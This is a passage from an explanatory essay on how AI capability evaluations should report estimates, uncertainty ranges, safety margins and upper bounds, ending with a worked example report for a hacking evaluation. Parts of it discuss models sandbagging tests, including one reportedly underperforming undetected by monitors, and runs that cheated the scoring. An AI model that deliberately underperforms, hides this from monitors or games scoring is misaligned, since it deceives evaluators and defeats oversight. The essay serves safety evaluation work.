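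### Which single figure is best

Even an evaluator who could state their uncertainty exactly would have to choose a single figure to publish. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) shows that the best choice depends on the penalty for each error. The mean is best if the penalty grows with the square of the error, and the median is best if the penalty grows in proportion to the error and is the same in both directions.

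For AI capabilities, an underestimate may cost more than an overestimate of the same size. Suppose every hour by which a report understates a time horizon costs c_u, and every hour by which it overstates it costs c_o. Let F(x) be the probability that the true horizon is no longer than x. An evaluator who is about to publish x can ask whether to raise it by a small amount d:

- If the true horizon is longer than x, which has probability 1 − F(x), raising the figure saves c_u × d.
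- If the true horizon is shorter, which has probability F(x), raising the figure costs c_o × d.

It is worth raising the figure until the expected saving equals the expected cost:

c_u × (1 − F(x)) = c_o × F(x)

Solving for F(x) gives

F(x) = c_u / (c_u + c_o)

The best figure is the one that has this probability of being at or above the true horizon. Statisticians call it a quantile.

If understating costs four times as much as overstating, the right quantile is 4/(4 + 1), or 80%. Suppose the evaluator's median is 12 hours and one standard deviation is a factor of two, which means roughly a two-thirds chance that the true horizon is between six and 24 hours. If the logarithm of the horizon follows a normal distribution, the 80% quantile is 0.84 standard deviations above the median:

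12 × 2^0.84 = 21.5 hours

The same beliefs about the model can produce very different figures:

| Cost of errors | Best single figure |
|---|---|
| Understating costs four times as much | 21.5 hours |
| Cost grows with the square of the error | 15.3 hours |
| Both directions cost the same | 12 hours |
| Overstating costs four times as much | 6.7 hours |

Gneiting's general result gives the 80% quantile whether the evaluator measures errors in hours or in doublings, as long as the penalty per unit is four times as large for underestimates as for overestimates.

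If a report doesn't say whether its estimate is a mean or a median, the estimate may be compared unfairly with others. In one of Gneiting's simulations, one forecaster knew exactly how an asset's price behaved and predicted the mean every day, while another always predicted 0.05. Over 100,000 forecasts, the second had a smaller average absolute error, 0.96 against 0.97, because the mean is the wrong figure to give when forecasts are scored that way. A forecaster with the same knowledge as the first who gave the median had an error of 0.86.

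### Keeping the estimate separate from the decision

An evaluator who publishes only 21.5 hours is judging how harmful overestimates and underestimates are, as well as what the model can do. An employer deciding which work to leave to an AI agent may lose more from an overestimate than from an underestimate, and would then want a figure closer to 6.7 hours. Someone studying the pace of progress probably wants the median.

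JCGM recommends that scientists report their best estimate with a realistic uncertainty instead of a deliberately "safe" one. Nobody can normally tell in advance which direction is safe, and exaggerated uncertainty also does harm, for example when it leads a company to throw away good products. People who need more caution can apply their own factor afterwards, but JCGM asks them to state it so that others can remove it.

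An evaluator can publish the median as its estimate and add a sentence such as "for a decision in which understating capability does four times as much harm as overstating it, the corresponding figure is 21.5 hours". The best argument for a cautious headline figure instead is that it could protect the public better, because many readers look only at the headline and a developer under commercial pressure may not add a margin of its own. But a cautious figure would mislead everyone for whom the balance of harms is different, and a developer that wants to ignore the danger can dispute it more easily than a neutral one.

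### Margins that count the same doubt twice

A cautious headline number causes a further problem if the person acting on it is also cautious, because the safety margin is then applied twice. Suppose a model becomes dangerous at a horizon of 40 hours, and the evaluator and the developer agree that understating is four times as bad as overstating. The evaluator multiplies the median of 12 hours by 1.79 and reports 21.5. The developer mistakes this for an unadjusted estimate, so it divides its 40-hour threshold by 1.79 and acts when the reported horizon reaches 22.3 hours.

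Either margin would have been right on its own. Together they multiply to 1.79², or 3.2, so the developer acts when the evaluator's median is only 12.5 hours. At that point, 40 hours is 1.68 standard deviations above the median, which is about the 95% quantile. Acting there makes sense if understating is about 21 times as bad as overstating, but both sides had agreed that it was four times as bad.

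Thompson and colleagues warn chemists about a similar mistake. A method's measured precision often already reflects the uncertainty of the recovery, so a laboratory that adds that uncertainty again counts it twice.

It is just as easy to end up with no safety margin, if the evaluator leaves it to the developer and the developer assumes that the report is already cautious. A report can prevent both mistakes by stating whether its figure includes a margin and, if so, how large it is.

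### When a report can claim an upper bound

Some decisions seem to need more than a range. For example, a developer that wants to release a model without safeguards would like to show that nobody could get it to do something dangerous. Evaluations rarely support such a claim, but Clymer's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* (Redwood Research) sets out the conditions under which they could.

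The claim has to be about one model in one setting, with the methods that exist at the time. Clymer doubts that any developer could assemble a test team to stand in for all future AI research. If the model stays on the developer's servers, the developer can repeat the test as methods improve and respond if a later result shows that the model is dangerous. It can't do this once the weights are public, because people can keep their copies.

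The test team must also be at least as capable as the people it stands in for. Clymer's example is a team of 100 full-time contractors, who would probably outnumber and outperform the individual terrorists likely to misuse a model, but not necessarily a government's hacking unit. The same test might therefore support an upper bound for individuals but not for states.

Then the developer has to deal with the model's own reasons for doing badly. Clymer's list includes sandbagging, a lingering reluctance to do harmful tasks, and a habit of imitating people where a less human strategy would work better. For each cause on the list, the developer has to show that it is unlikely or that further training removes it. The second option requires three things:

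- The behaviour appears in the training tasks if it appears in the test.
- The training penalises the behaviour, which requires people to recognise poor work when they see it.
- The penalty removes the behaviour.

Clymer gives an example of how this can fail. A developer trains a model on five of ten dangerous tasks and tests it on the other five. The model sandbags only on a task about secretly cooperating with other AI systems. A random split has a 50% chance of putting that task in the test set. If it does, the training never penalises the sandbagging, and the test score is still too low.

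Clymer thought that models at the time were not capable enough for targeted sandbagging, so developers might not need to rule it out by training. This is now harder to argue, since OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra, when told to underperform, can do so without its monitors noticing.

Clymer allows elicitation to fall slightly short, because a safety margin can cover the difference. But the conditions are demanding, and most reports meet few of them. An evaluator who met them could say that a group of up to ten people, using methods published before the test, would be unlikely to exceed a certain score. For other reports, "the upper end of our range" is more accurate than "upper bound".

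### Acting on the upper end of a forecast

Apollo Research has proposed that evaluators forecast a range of results for a particular kind of actor, such as one willing to spend $1 million on elicitation four years from now. This is a less demanding standard than proving that a model can't do something. If the 95% upper bound of the forecast crossed a threshold agreed in advance, the developer would treat the model differently. Apollo thinks evaluators could base these forecasts on trends in how results improve with money, staff time and computing power, and on how wrong their earlier forecasts were.

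Under the quantile rule, acting on the 95% quantile is right if a missed danger is 19 times as bad as an unnecessary safeguard, since 19/(19 + 1) is 95%. Many people would accept that ratio for a catastrophe, though perhaps not for a modest rise in online fraud. For Kestrel, the 95% quantile is about 72%, which is above the developer's 70% threshold, so the developer would introduce safeguards. If a missed danger were only four times as bad, the developer would use the 80% quantile, which is about 68%, and would not introduce them.

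The approach has an advantage over a fixed margin because a weaker test leaves more uncertainty, which widens the forecast and raises its upper end. A developer that tests carelessly is therefore more likely to have to act, provided the evaluator admits how much the test left out.

Its weakness is that evaluators know least about the upper end of a forecast. Two evaluators might both estimate a median horizon of 12 hours. If one thinks a standard deviation is a factor of two, the 95% quantile is 37.5 hours. If the other thinks it is a factor of three, the quantile is 73 hours. With a 40-hour threshold, they would give opposite advice even though they agree about the median. A developer that wanted to avoid safeguards could argue for the narrower range.

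Evaluators can check whether their ranges are wide enough by comparing them with later results from better elicitation. If the 95% upper ends were set correctly, the later results should exceed about one in 20 of them. If they exceeded five out of 20 and the cases were independent, the ranges would almost certainly be too narrow, because correctly set upper ends would be exceeded that often only about 0.3% of the time. Such a record takes years to build. Until evaluators have one, the 95% expresses only their own confidence, and later results may exceed the upper ends much more often than one time in 20.

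### An example report entry

An entry for Kestrel could keep the measurements apart from the inferences. The first part describes the test:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Target quantity | Average success rate on hacking tasks of this kind, for ten skilled people with three months to prepare and up to 200 million tokens per attempt |
| Raw result | 560 successes in 1,000 runs, five on each of 200 tasks: 56% |
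| Breadth | 130 tasks solved in at least two of the five runs |
| Protocol | A version of the model that doesn't refuse; a general scaffold, the best of three on separate practice tasks; 20 million tokens per run, counting input, output and reasoning; feedback on whether each answer is right |
| Lower budgets | 45% at 2 million tokens and 53% at 10 million |
| Slope at the cap | (56 − 53)/0.301 = 10 points per tenfold increase, so still rising |
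| Cheating rule | 40 runs exploited the scoring and count as failures. The score would be 58% without them and 60% if they counted as successes |

The breadth figure uses a rule from McFadyen and colleagues, who require two successful runs so that one lucky attempt doesn't count as a new ability. The protocol includes feedback because attackers usually get it.

The second part gives the allowances, in percentage points:

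| Source of error | Allowance, with range | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of tasks | 0 (−6 to +6) | Random error with 200 tasks |
| Larger budget | +6 (3 to 9) | Of 250 runs that reached the limit, the evaluator continued a random 50 to 200 million tokens, and 12 succeeded |
| Better scaffold or further training | +3 (0 to 8) | Judgement: the three scaffolds differed by under two points, but the evaluator tried no fine-tuning |
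| Cheating on tasks the model could do | +1 (0 to 4) | Judgement: some of the 40 runs might have succeeded honestly |
| Undetected cheating | −1 (−4 to 0) | Reviewers read 100 of the successful runs and found two more exploits |
| Leaked answers | −1 (−2 to 0) | 30 tasks are public, and the model scored eight points higher on them than on private tasks of similar difficulty |

The central allowances add up to eight points, which gives the estimate of 64%. The slope alone would have implied a gain of ten points for a tenfold increase in the budget. The evaluator used six because the continued runs measured the gain directly.

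Adding all the highest allowances would give 83%, and adding all the lowest would give 47%. But independent errors are unlikely to all fall on the same side, so the evaluator combines their distances from the central values by squaring them. The upper end of the range is

64 + √(6² + 3² + 5² + 3² + 1² + 1²) = 73%

and the same calculation gives a lower end of 56%. This is only approximate. JCGM notes that ranges combine in this way only if the errors follow normal distributions, and here two of the ranges are guesses. The errors may not be independent either. A better scaffold could solve some of the same tasks as a larger budget, in which case 64% counts part of the gain twice and is too high.

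The entry should also state that the 64% estimate includes no safety margin and doesn't cover real networks defended by people. Readers can work out from the range that there is roughly a 10% chance that the true rate is above 70%. The developer should then introduce the safeguards if missing a danger would be more than about nine times as bad as introducing an unnecessary safeguard.

The last part of the entry lists what would change the estimate. The evaluator would raise it if another scaffold or fine-tuning added more than eight points on the same tasks. They would lower it if a fuller review found cheating in more than 7% of the successful runs, since that would remove more than four points. They would test again if the developer updated the model, or after six months even without an update, because better methods may have appeared by then.
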